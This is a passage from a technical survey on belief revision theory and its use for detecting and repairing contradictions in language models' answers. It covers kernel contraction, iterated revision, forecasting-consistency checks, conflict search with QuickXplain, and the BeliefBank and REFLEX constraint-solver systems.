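Because a program can't store an infinite belief set, it stores a belief base, a finite list of statements, and derives the rest. Two bases with the same consequences can lead to different beliefs after the same new information is added. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob also has the basic belief that the party will support the subsidy, but his other one is that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Abe and Bob agree on everything until they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Asking a language model what it currently believes could not show whether its beliefs are structured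 like Abe's or Bob's. A test would have to change one belief and check which others change.

Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction works directly on a base. A kernel for *p* is a set of basic beliefs that entails *p* but would not if any member were removed. To give up *p*, the believer removes at least one member of every kernel, as selected by an incision function. The four swan beliefs form a single kernel for "the bird is white", so removing one of them is enough. For "the shop is open", the kernels are the two sets of assumptions in de Kleer's label, so giving up "open" means dropping the assumption about the lights and the one about either the website's hours or the day. When *p* is a contradiction, its kernels are the minimal inconsistent sets of the base.

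The beliefs in a base can be ranked too. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, gives the example of a suspect who says he went swimming at the beach. The sun was shining that day, and the investigator firmly believes that swimming at the beach in the sun gives people a tan, but the suspect has no tan. The investigator ranks the rule first, the sunshine second and the suspect's word last. The method keeps as much as it can from the top level, then from the next, and so on, without contradicting the new observation. Here it keeps the rule and the sunshine, so the investigator concludes that the suspect lied.

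Bases also suit language models better because these models already contradict themselves. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one containing every statement. A model with contradictory beliefs about Canberra and one with contradictory beliefs about arithmetic would therefore have the same belief set, and no repair could recover the difference. Their bases would remain distinct, and a program could make either one consistent by removing a member of each minimal inconsistent subset. The program could also add a new statement first and remove any conflict afterwards, much as Doyle's system does.

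The drawback is that the result depends on how the list is written. Critics object that two ways of expressing the same beliefs shouldn't lead to different revisions. Nebel replies that the form of a base can carry information about which statements matter. That defense works for a code of law, whose drafters chose its clauses, but less well for a list of sentences that a program has extracted from a model's answers, because the division into sentences may be accidental.

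### Recovery

The recovery postulate for contraction is

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

If a believer gives up *p* and then accepts it again, every old belief comes back. This rule is meant to stop the believer from giving up more than necessary, and it fits simple cases, such as someone who doubts and then confirms that there is a dollar in her pocket.

The best-known counterexample to recovery concerns Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter. The book turns out to be a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a child, and therefore that she had a son or a daughter. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only source for either.

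Closure causes this. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son must also believe "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional does not help to show that she had a child, so every remainder keeps it, and it restores the belief in a son as soon as the belief in a child returns. Similarly, someone who believed that George was a mass murderer, and then gave up the belief that he was a criminal at all, must conclude that he is a mass murderer on learning that he shoplifted. A truth maintenance system restores a conclusion when its reason returns, but recovery also restores the reason when the conclusion returns.

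Belief bases avoid the problem because the conditional was never in the base. A weaker requirement prevents needless losses instead, by allowing a basic belief to be removed only if it contributes to the entailment of *p*. Nobody has found a convincing replacement for belief sets. The best candidate, severe withdrawal, keeps *q* when *q* itself is more entrenched than *p*. But under this rule, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means also giving up the other. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* could not give up each of them independently.

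The dispute over recovery matters less for revision than its fame suggests. As Gärdenfors shows, the Levi identity turns a contraction into a proper revision whether or not the contraction satisfies recovery, and severe withdrawal leads to the same revisions as ordinary entrenchment. Recovery makes a difference when a believer gives up a belief without replacing it, for instance when a user withdraws an earlier statement in a conversation and later restores part of it.

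### Repeated revision

The postulates above cover a single change, but a conversation contains many. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that a revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it follows a plausibility ranking of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions that settle every statement as true or false. The worlds that fit all of the believer's current beliefs rank highest. On learning *p*, the believer adopts the beliefs that hold in the most plausible worlds where *p* is true. This produces a new belief set but not the new ranking that the next revision needs.

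Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. Here ⊢ means "entails" and ⊬ means "does not entail".

- DP1: If *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* * *p*) * *q* = *K* * *q*. If a more specific report follows a vague one, the vague one makes no difference.
- DP2: If *q* ⊢ ¬*p*, then (*K* * *p*) * *q* = *K* * *q*. If the second report contradicts the first, the first has no lasting effect.
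- DP3: If *K* * *q* ⊢ *p*, then (*K* * *p*) * *q* ⊢ *p*. If *q* alone would lead to a belief in *p*, learning *p* beforehand does not prevent it.
- DP4: If *K* * *q* ⊬ ¬*p*, then (*K* * *p*) * *q* ⊬ ¬*p*. If *q* alone would not lead the believer to reject *p*, it still does not after *p*.

In terms of worlds, learning *p* may make the *p*-worlds more plausible relative to the others but never less, and it must not reorder the worlds within either group. Opinions differ widely on how far the *p*-worlds should move. One objection to DP2 is that it can make a believer give up information that nobody has questioned. Suppose a warden reports that the bird in the trap is black and has a ring on its leg, and the believer then learns that the bird is not black. This contradicts the report as a whole, so DP2 makes the believer forget the ring as well.

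Lexicographic revision, one method that satisfies all four, ranks every world in which the new statement is true above every world in which it is false. Minimal revision changes the ranking less, moving only the highest-ranked worlds in which the statement is true to the top and leaving the others in their existing order. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can find the truth wherever any method can, while minimal revision sometimes fails to. So the principle of changing as little as possible, which motivates AGM theory, can make beliefs less accurate over a series of revisions.

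Aravanis studies the training of simple neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, such as one that classifies black-and-white images. Each output is a true-or-false function of the inputs, so a logical formula can express what the network "believes", and every adjustment of the weights moves the network from one belief set to another. Aravanis had earlier modeled these steps with full meet operations, which have the forgetful behavior described above. The 2025 paper shows that lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction can model them too, in line with Darwiche and Pearl's approach. This result describes training after the fact, and does not show that the training algorithm, which adjusts weights to reduce error, makes rational or minimal changes. It also does not extend to language models, whose calculations are not limited to zeros and ones.

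### Information that should not be accepted

The success postulate requires a believer to accept every input, however implausible. A chatbot that followed it would agree with whatever its user said last. If an input contradicted itself, the believer would have to accept every statement in the language.

Non-prioritized revision drops this requirement, and its versions treat doubtful inputs differently. Semi-revision adds the input to a belief base and then restores consistency, possibly by removing the input. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, the believer has a protected core of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts it. In credibility-limited revision, the believer accepts only statements from a set marked as credible. In selective revision, the believer accepts part of the input. For example, if someone who saw a bird at dusk reports that it was black,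 the believer might accept only that it was dark.

All of these also require a judgment about which inputs to trust, which the logic does not supply. A protected core prevents a chatbot from giving in to false claims, but it also protects any errors in the core.

Even true and credible information doesn't always call for revision, because the world may have changed. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns instead that somebody has just put a book there, she shouldn't draw that conclusion. Researchers call the second case updating, which follows different rules. A program that corrects a language model has to distinguish answers that were always wrong from those that have become outdated.

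### Storing reasons or only beliefs

A belief set does not record why the believer accepts each belief. On the foundations theory, which truth maintenance systems follow, a believer should give up a belief when it loses its justification. On the coherence theory, the believer doesn't need to track a belief's justification and can keep the belief as long as it fits with the others. A rational change, on this theory, keeps the beliefs consistent and preserves as much of the old state as possible.

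In the shop example, Doyle's system drops "the shop is open" once both of its justifications fail. A believer who follows the coherence theory may keep believing it, since nothing contradicts it and dropping it would mean losing another belief. The foundations theory gives the better answer here, but it looks less attractive for ordinary knowledge. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could not say where they learned it, and it would be odd to call them irrational for still believing it.

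Gärdenfors preferred the coherence theory to the foundations theory. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had exaggerated the difference and that recording reasons was the most direct way to implement the coherence approach on a computer. Belief bases seem to fall between the two theories, since a derived belief disappears along with the basic beliefs that entail it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the contrast between belief bases and belief sets as the same dispute. Coherentists think that beliefs support each other, but they are unlikely to count trivial consequences such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" among those beliefs.

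For language models, the answer probably depends on where a belief came from. A program can record the reasons for statements made in a conversation and so apply the foundations theory to them, but it can only compare what a model learned in training with the model's other beliefs.

### How hard revision is to compute

When a believer already has beliefs, the difficulty of revising them depends on how the believer chooses which to give up. Nebel showed that even with no initial beliefs, revision is at least as hard as checking that a formula is true in every possible case, a problem for which no known method is always fast. Problems exactly this hard are called co-NP-complete. Surveys often put revision in a single complexity class without mentioning how the choice of beliefs affects it. Almeida and Casals, for example, call AGM operations generally "co-NP-complete".

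Nebel measured the difficulty of revision by counting a program's calls to a hypothetical perfect solver for the question "Can these statements all be true together?". Full meet revision needs only a few calls, one to check whether the new statement conflicts with the base and another to check whether the conclusion follows. A base with a strict ranking, one statement per level, is also manageable. The program goes down the list and keeps each statement that is compatible with the new information and what it has kept so far, using one call per statement. Such problems belong to the class Δ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>, which allows a number of calls that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

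A base without a ranking is harder to revise. A conclusion counts only if it follows from every maximal subset of the base that is compatible with the new statement. A base that contains 30 independent statements and their 30 negations, for example, can have more than a billion such subsets. Nebel proved that this form of revision is complete for Π<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>, a class that researchers believe is harder even with the solver's help. Ranking the statements in levels leaves the problem in the same class if several statements can share a level.

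In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analyzed revision methods that compare possible worlds. Mukesh Dalal's method prefers the worlds that differ from the old beliefs in the fewest basic facts. Ken Satoh's is based on which facts differ, not how many. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) reports the established result that deciding whether a conclusion follows is Θ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>-complete for Dalal's method and Π<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>-complete for Satoh's. Problems in Θ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub> need only a logarithmic number of calls to an NP oracle. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that even long sequences of many different kinds of revision and contraction stay within Δ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>.

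Simpler statements make revision easier to compute under some methods but not others. Dalal's method remains just as hard even when every statement is a basic rule linking at most two facts. Revising a strictly ranked base becomes easy as soon as the statements are simple enough for a fast consistency check, as rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one" are. A complete ranking of the beliefs therefore both settles what to give up and reduces the computation. However, a ranking of everything in a belief set, including the derived statements, can be exponentially larger than the base, so in practice a program has to rank the base.

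## Benchmarks and checks that detect contradictions

A program has to find a model's conflicting beliefs before it can revise them. Early tests compared pairs of answers. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Birds can ___", and their negations, such as "Birds cannot ___". The models often filled both gaps with the same word. ParaRel, a set of test sentences from 2021, checks whether a model completes a fact the same way after a rewording. BECEL, from 2022, tests several kinds of consistency, including transitivity, which requires a model that accepts "A implies B" and "B implies C" to also accept "A implies C".

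### Pairs of answers in newer models

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on twelve models that had only been pre-trained, the largest with 14 billion weights. They converted each next-token probability into an estimate of whether the token is an acceptable continuation, then counted how often a model followed a logical rule better than chance. For example, a model should accept exactly one of "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog". On rules of this kind, the models beat chance in only 16% to 23% of cases.

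Larger models often did worse on implication. For example, a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" should also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". The smallest Gemma model beat chance on such rules in 80% of cases, but the largest did so in only 45%. The larger models gave the specific word, "dog", a higher probability than the general one, "mammal". This makes sense for predicting text, because people who describe a golden retriever rarely call it a mammal. The conversion from probabilities to acceptability is meant to remove this effect but may not do so completely. Hofweber and colleagues' argument also applies here, because a model that has only learned to predict text is not defective when its predictions conflict.

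Fact-checking is a fairer test because it asks the model directly what is true. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2025) compares a model's verdict on "A and B" with its verdicts on each fact alone, and fine-tunes the model to make these verdicts more consistent. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* instead tests separately whether a model can verify each proposed answer to a quiz question and whether it can refute it. On 800 answers from two benchmarks, three large models both verified and refuted the same answer about 30% of the time. With prompts that asked for a step-by-step analysis, the rate on one benchmark was 59% for GPT models and 20% for Claude models. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

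The contradictions helped identify doubtful answers. On one benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score, the large models scored 0.74 on answers they either verified or refuted, but not both. They scored 0.66 when they had to give a single verdict on every answer. But the higher score covers only 58% of the answers. It comes from leaving out the doubtful ones, which the models are no better at judging.

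### Forecasts that guarantee somebody a profit

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because the right answers aren't known yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put logically related questions to a model in separate queries and treated its forecasts as prices in a betting market. Their measure of inconsistency, called arbitrage, is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against those prices.

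In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Suppose a model gives the Republicans and the Democrats each a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. If the trader moves both prices to 50%, they lose 0.182 on the winning party (ln 0.5 − ln 0.6) and gain 0.223 on the losing party (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4). The total profit is 0.041 whoever wins. No other pair of prices guarantees more, so this is the model's inconsistency.

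Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit reached 0.01, which is about what forecasts of 50% and 60% would give when they should total 100%. The logarithms give more weight to errors near certainty, so forecasts of 89% and 1%, which also miss the total by ten points, give a profit of 0.057.

The study applied ten checks to questions from prediction websites and questions generated from news articles. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency on some of these checks and its Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Since a lower Brier score is better, a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

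| Check | Requirement | Prediction websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of *A* and not-*A* add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of *A* get the same chance | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If *A* implies *B*, *B* is at least as likely as *A* | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | The chance of *A*, times the chance of *B* given *A*, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
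| Expected evidence | The chance of *A* is the weighted average of its chances with and without *B* | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best. On news questions, more inconsistency on the negation check went with better accuracy, the opposite of what was expected. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Inconsistency across all ten checks predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The study also covered few forecasters.

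In a second experiment, Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. They replaced the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with the trader's corrected prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or closer to the actual outcomes. The trader's guarantee applies to the related questions as a group, not to the single question a user asked. In the election example, the correction worsens the forecast for the winning party by lowering it from 60% to 50%.

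### Checking a whole set of forecasts

A model can pass every check on a list and still be incoherent in a way that none of them covers. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that provides a complete test. It states that a set of forecasts fits some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets against those forecasts guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book. Isaiah Andrews proposed using this theorem to evaluate and train language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Andrews and Sarkar applied it to fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026).

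Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within each of 14 overlapping ranges. The researchers asked about each range in a separate session, then used a standard optimization method to find the most profitable bets against the model's estimates. In one case, the model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 78.33%. At those odds, a trader who buys a bet paying a third of a dollar on each narrow range and sells one with the same payout on the wide range gains 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

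Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the models hardly differed in accuracy. Their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models showed a clear difference. Some models were also trained on data from after the test period, which may have included the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks make it hard to trust measurements of forecasting accuracy.

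Coherence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note from a user who claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the incoherence almost to zero, but users normally ask one question at a time.

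A model can get a perfect consistency score and still be wrong about everything. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that somebody who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. On factual questions, the model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital is also consistent but wrong. If training corrects that mistake in some contexts but not others, the model becomes more accurate on average, but its consistency score falls.

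### Three statements that cannot all be true

A program that checks claims only in pairs can miss a contradiction among three. For example, the claims "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cara" and "Cara is taller than Anna" cannot all be true, because Anna would have to be taller than herself. But any two of them can be true together, so the program would find nothing wrong.

Checking every group of three would catch this conflict but miss larger ones. Suppose four colleagues each work in one of three offices, and there is a claim for each pair that the two do not share an office. At least two people must share, so the six claims conflict. If any one claim is dropped, the other five can all be true. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, use the same idea to construct conflicts of any size that comparing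 pairs cannot detect.

Andrews and Sarkar knew how the questions in their experiment were related because they had constructed them. With claims taken from documents or from a model's answers, these relationships aren't known in advance, so He and colleagues use a language model as the judge. A program gives the judge a group of claims and prompts it to decide whether they can all be true together. The judge sometimes reports a conflict that does not exist or misses a real one, and it becomes less reliable as the list gets longer.

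### Searching for a conflict

The program looks for a minimal inconsistent set with a divide-and-conquer method called QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004. Suppose there are eight claims: the three about height and five unrelated ones. The judge reports that the eight conflict. The program splits them into two groups of four, and the second group happens to contain all three claims about height and one about Dan's dog. The search then proceeds as follows:

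1. The judge finds that the second group conflicts by itself, so the program discards the other four claims.
2. The program sets aside "Anna is taller than Ben" and the claim about the dog. The remaining two claims are consistent, so the conflict needs at least one of the two it set aside.
3. It puts "Anna is taller than Ben" back, and the conflict returns. The claim about the dog is unnecessary and the one about Anna and Ben is not.
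4. It tries leaving out each of the other two claims in turn. Both times the conflict disappears, so the program needs to keep both.

The search ends with exactly the three claims about height. It takes about seven queries, whereas comparing all 28 pairs would have found nothing.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, stated that verifying consistency takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. The revised version drops this claim. A judge that never made mistakes could say whether a set is consistent after a single query about the whole set, and the difficulty lies in locating the conflict. The revised paper proves that if one conflict of *k* claims is hidden among *N* claims, any method that always finds it needs at least

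log<sub>2</sub>(*N* choose *k*)

queries in the worst case, rounded up. "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* claims out of *N*. The judge has only two possible answers, so in the worst case a query eliminates no more than half of the possibilities. Three claims out of 30 can be picked in 4,060 ways, which means at least 12 queries. QuickXplain needs a number of queries roughly proportional to *k* log *N*, which is close to this minimum when conflicts are small.

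Finding every conflict can still take exponentially long, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Suppose 30 people each claim that they were at a party with at most 14 guests. Any 14 of these claims can be true together, but any 15 conflict, so there are more than 155 million minimal inconsistent sets. He and colleagues avoid listing them all by finding one conflict, removing a claim, and asking the judge again.

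All of these guarantees assume a reliable judge. If the judge wrongly reports a conflict in one half of the claims, the program discards the other half and may report a conflict between compatible claims. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer would help if the errors were independent. With an error rate of 20%, a majority of 15 answers would be wrong less than 7% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were identical in all five attempts. In their paper, He and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they ask each question only once in their experiments.

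### Removing as few claims as possible

Minimal inconsistent sets correspond to the nogoods of truth maintenance and the kernels of belief bases. A hitting set contains at least one claim from every minimal inconsistent set, so removing it makes the whole collection consistent. Hansson's incision function selects a hitting set but does not specify which one, while He and colleagues aim for the smallest.

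Suppose there are two more claims: Ben is taller than Dan, and Dan is taller than Anna. The five claims now contain two minimal inconsistent sets:

- Anna is taller than Ben, Ben than Cara, and Cara than Anna.
- Anna is taller than Ben, Ben than Dan, and Dan than Anna.

Both conflicts contain "Anna is taller than Ben", so removing this claim resolves them. Keeping it would mean removing two claims, one from each conflict. Finding the smallest set of claims whose removal resolves every conflict (the smallest hitting set) is hard in general, so the program repeatedly removes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflicts. With *m* conflicts, this removes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as necessary, which is about 3.3 times as many for ten conflicts.

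The smallest repair is not always the most accurate. If Anna is in fact the tallest and Ben comes second, the only false claims are that Cara and Dan are taller than Anna. The smallest repair keeps both of these and removes a true claim. The remaining four claims are consistent, but they make Ben the tallest and Anna the shortest. Someone who had measured Anna and Ben would choose the larger repair, but the method cannot use such evidence. As He and colleagues themselves warn, consistency should not be equated with truth.

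The search method was tested on lists of claims built from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER, and compared with showing a model the whole list and asking it for a consistent subset. The F1 score combines the proportion of kept claims that belong to the correct set with the proportion of the correct set that was kept. On VitaminC, the five models scored between 0.72 and 0.95 when asked directly and between 0.96 and 0.98 with the search. On FEVER, the range rose from 0.85–0.98 to about 0.98. When asked directly, models mostly removed too many claims. Mistral Large kept only 60% of the compatible claims on VitaminC, compared with 98% with the search.

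A program that removed nothing from the VitaminC lists would score between 0.89 and 0.97, because 24 to 28 of the 30 claims in each list are compatible. Most of the improvement over direct questioning therefore comes from removing fewer compatible claims by mistake. The planted conflicts in both datasets are between two claims, so neither dataset tests conflicts that appear only when three or more claims are taken together. A third, artificial dataset includes conflicts among three claims, such as A happening before B, B before C, and C before A. On that dataset the score rose only from 0.64 to 0.72, and a third of the claims that the search kept did not belong to the correct set.

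The search's advantage may also shrink as models improve. In the revised paper, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FEVER when asked directly than with the search. But the lists were short, and a stronger model could still do poorly on longer ones.

### Leaving contradictions in place

A program can also keep a contradiction without letting it spread. In classical logic, one contradiction about a drug would let a program derive anything about any other drug. Paraconsistent logics prevent this. The reasoner in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* uses such a logic and records the evidence for and against each statement separately, so a statement can have one, both or neither.

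To demonstrate it, the researchers built a medication-safety knowledge base from 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately included some false rules, such as one that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. Since Valium is a benzodiazepine, the reasoner concluded that Valium is not addictive. It drew 712 conclusions in all, and GPT-4o tried three times to verify each one and three times to refute it.

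The reasoner found 92 contradictions between the knowledge base and GPT-4o's judgment. In 25 of them, the knowledge base implied that an opioid was not addictive. In another 11, it implied that a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, was safe for people with asthma. Conclusions drawn from correct rules, such as the conclusion that ibuprofen relieves pain, were unaffected. The model could neither verify nor refute the conclusion about whether aspirin is safe for the heart, which is appropriate for a drug that helps some patients and causes bleeding in others.

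A search for minimal inconsistent sets within the knowledge base could have missed these errors, because a false rule need not contradict any other statement there. The reasoner found them only because it compared the conclusions with a second source. This works as long as the second source doesn't share the mistake. If GPT-4o had also answered that opioids were harmless, the reasoner would have reported no problem. The demonstration also favored the model, since the researchers had planted the errors in the rules, whereas in ordinary use the error might be in the model instead.

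Unlike de Kleer's system, which keeps incompatible assumptions in separate environments, the paraconsistent reasoner keeps both sides of a conflict in the same set of statements. It has no procedure for settling the conflict, and the researchers leave belief revision and truth maintenance to future work. A record of justifications could trace all 25 contradictions about opioids back to the rule behind them, so a person could correct that rule once instead of reviewing each drug.

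## BeliefBank and REFLEX: repairing a model's answers with a constraint solver

Resolving a contradiction means choosing which statement to give up. Several systems for language models leave that choice to a solver for weighted MaxSAT, the problem of marking each statement true or false so that the total penalty for broken constraints is as small as possible. The solver corrects only a record of the model's answers, and the model's weights stay fixed.

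Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built *BeliefBank* (2021), an early system of this kind, and cited de Kleer's truth maintenance system as one of its forerunners. Much of the same team followed it in 2023 with REFLEX, in which the model also supplies the constraints.

### BeliefBank: stored answers and hand-written rules

BeliefBank stores each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence. It might store "a poodle is a dog" as true with a weight of 0.9. Weighted constraints connect the sentences. For example, if something is a dog, it has a tail, and the penalty for breaking this rule is 0.8. Two rules can express that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

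The solver has to respect the rules without changing the model's answers more than necessary. It treats each answer as another constraint, so rejecting "a poodle is a dog" adds a penalty of 0.9. A scaling factor, which the researchers chose using a separate set of facts, balances the answers against the rules. In one case, the model's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

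A second mechanism, feedback, changes the model's initial answers. Before asking a new question, the program adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to the context. The model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the context included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The program can pick the beliefs at random or use the constraints to find those that a wrong answer would contradict most strongly.

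The test used 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 constraints drawn mostly from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. The model was Macaw, a question-answering program from 2021, tiny by current standards. Consistency is the share of constraints that hold, counting only those whose condition the system believes. Accuracy is the F1 score, which compares the statements the system accepts with those that are true.

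| Method | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback with random beliefs about the subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Random feedback raised accuracy by more than eight points but did not change consistency, so accuracy can rise without consistency rising too, even in a system designed to raise both.

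The test helped the solver because nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements it accepted, and some of the rules made two categories exclusive. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusivity rules work well on a model that says "yes" too often, because the only way to fix a broken one is to change a "yes" to a "no".

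The other feature is the answer key, which the researchers made by labeling some statements by hand and using the constraints to derive the labels of the rest. A solver that enforces the same constraints pushes the answers toward that key, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test was made. The constraints were mostly true, so the gain is real for these animals and plants, but the result does not show what would happen with less reliable rules.

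Even good rules sometimes produced a bad repair. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such features to being a cat. Together these rules outweighed a strong rule against it, and the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. This can happen because the solver adds penalties together. If three weak rules carry a penalty of 0.4 each, breaking all of them adds 1.2, which is more than the penalty for giving up a belief held with a confidence of 0.9. Nebel's ranked belief bases would not allow this, because they satisfy the highest-ranked beliefs first and no number of lower-ranked beliefs can override them.

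Feedback can also spread an early mistake. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that answer led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog. A person can limit this by correcting mistakes early. When somebody corrected the bad beliefs (about six on average) after the first tenth of the questions, the final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

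### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

BeliefBank works only on subjects for which somebody has collected rules. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by asking the model for the rules. Its system, REFLEX, takes a multiple-choice question and builds a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them. The model was Entailer, which has 11 billion weights and was already trained to answer questions and explain its answers.

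One of the test questions asks what heating ice will do, and the correct option is that it will leave a puddle. REFLEX proceeds as follows:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model whether the statement is true and records the answer and its confidence. This is called self-querying.
3. It writes the negation, "Heating ice will not leave a puddle", asks about it separately, and adds a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
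4. It asks the model for premises that would together entail the statement. Here they are that heating ice will cause it to melt and that melting ice will result in a puddle.
5. It asks whether the premises really imply the statement and records the model's confidence in that rule.
6. It repeats the process for each premise and each negation, up to five levels deep. Working back from a conclusion to its possible reasons in this way is called backward chaining.
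7. It adds two rules about the options. At least one must be true, whatever the cost. No two should be true, but the solver may break this rule at a price because some questions have several valid answers.

Self-querying is necessary because a model can generate an explanation that it labels false when queried directly. It can also label an explanation true but its conclusion false. Entailer labeled both premises about the ice true, along with the claim that they imply a puddle, but it labeled false the statement that heating ice would leave one. The solver changed that last label to true because doing so removed the conflict at the lowest penalty, and REFLEX answered the question correctly.

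The average graph has more than 350 nodes. The solver takes less than a millisecond per graph, but building the graph takes about ten seconds if the model calls run in parallel and several minutes if they run sequentially.

### A worked example: the spider and the giraffe

Another question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. Entailer accepted both options and was more confident about the spider. The numbers below are invented, and the graph is a simplified version of the paper's that omits a second line of reasoning about rodents.

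| Statement | Model's answer | Confidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffes give live birth | True | 0.80 |
| Spiders give live birth | True | 0.90 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | True | 0.70 |
| Mammals give live birth | True | 0.95 |
| A giraffe is a mammal | True | 0.95 |

The last two statements imply the first, and the penalty for breaking that rule is 0.90. Exactly one of the statements about spiders should be true, and the penalty for breaking that rule is 1.00. Accepting both options also has a penalty of 1.00, and the solver may not reject both.

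Flipping a statement from true to false adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that statement. A repair's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for its flips and for the rules that remain broken.

| Statements rejected | Flips | Broken rules | Total cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| Spiders give live birth | 0.90 | 0 | **0.90** | **0.41** |
| Spiders do not give live birth | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
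| Giraffes give live birth | 0.80 | 1.90 | 2.70 | 0.07 |
| Giraffes give live birth; spiders do not give live birth | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.09 |

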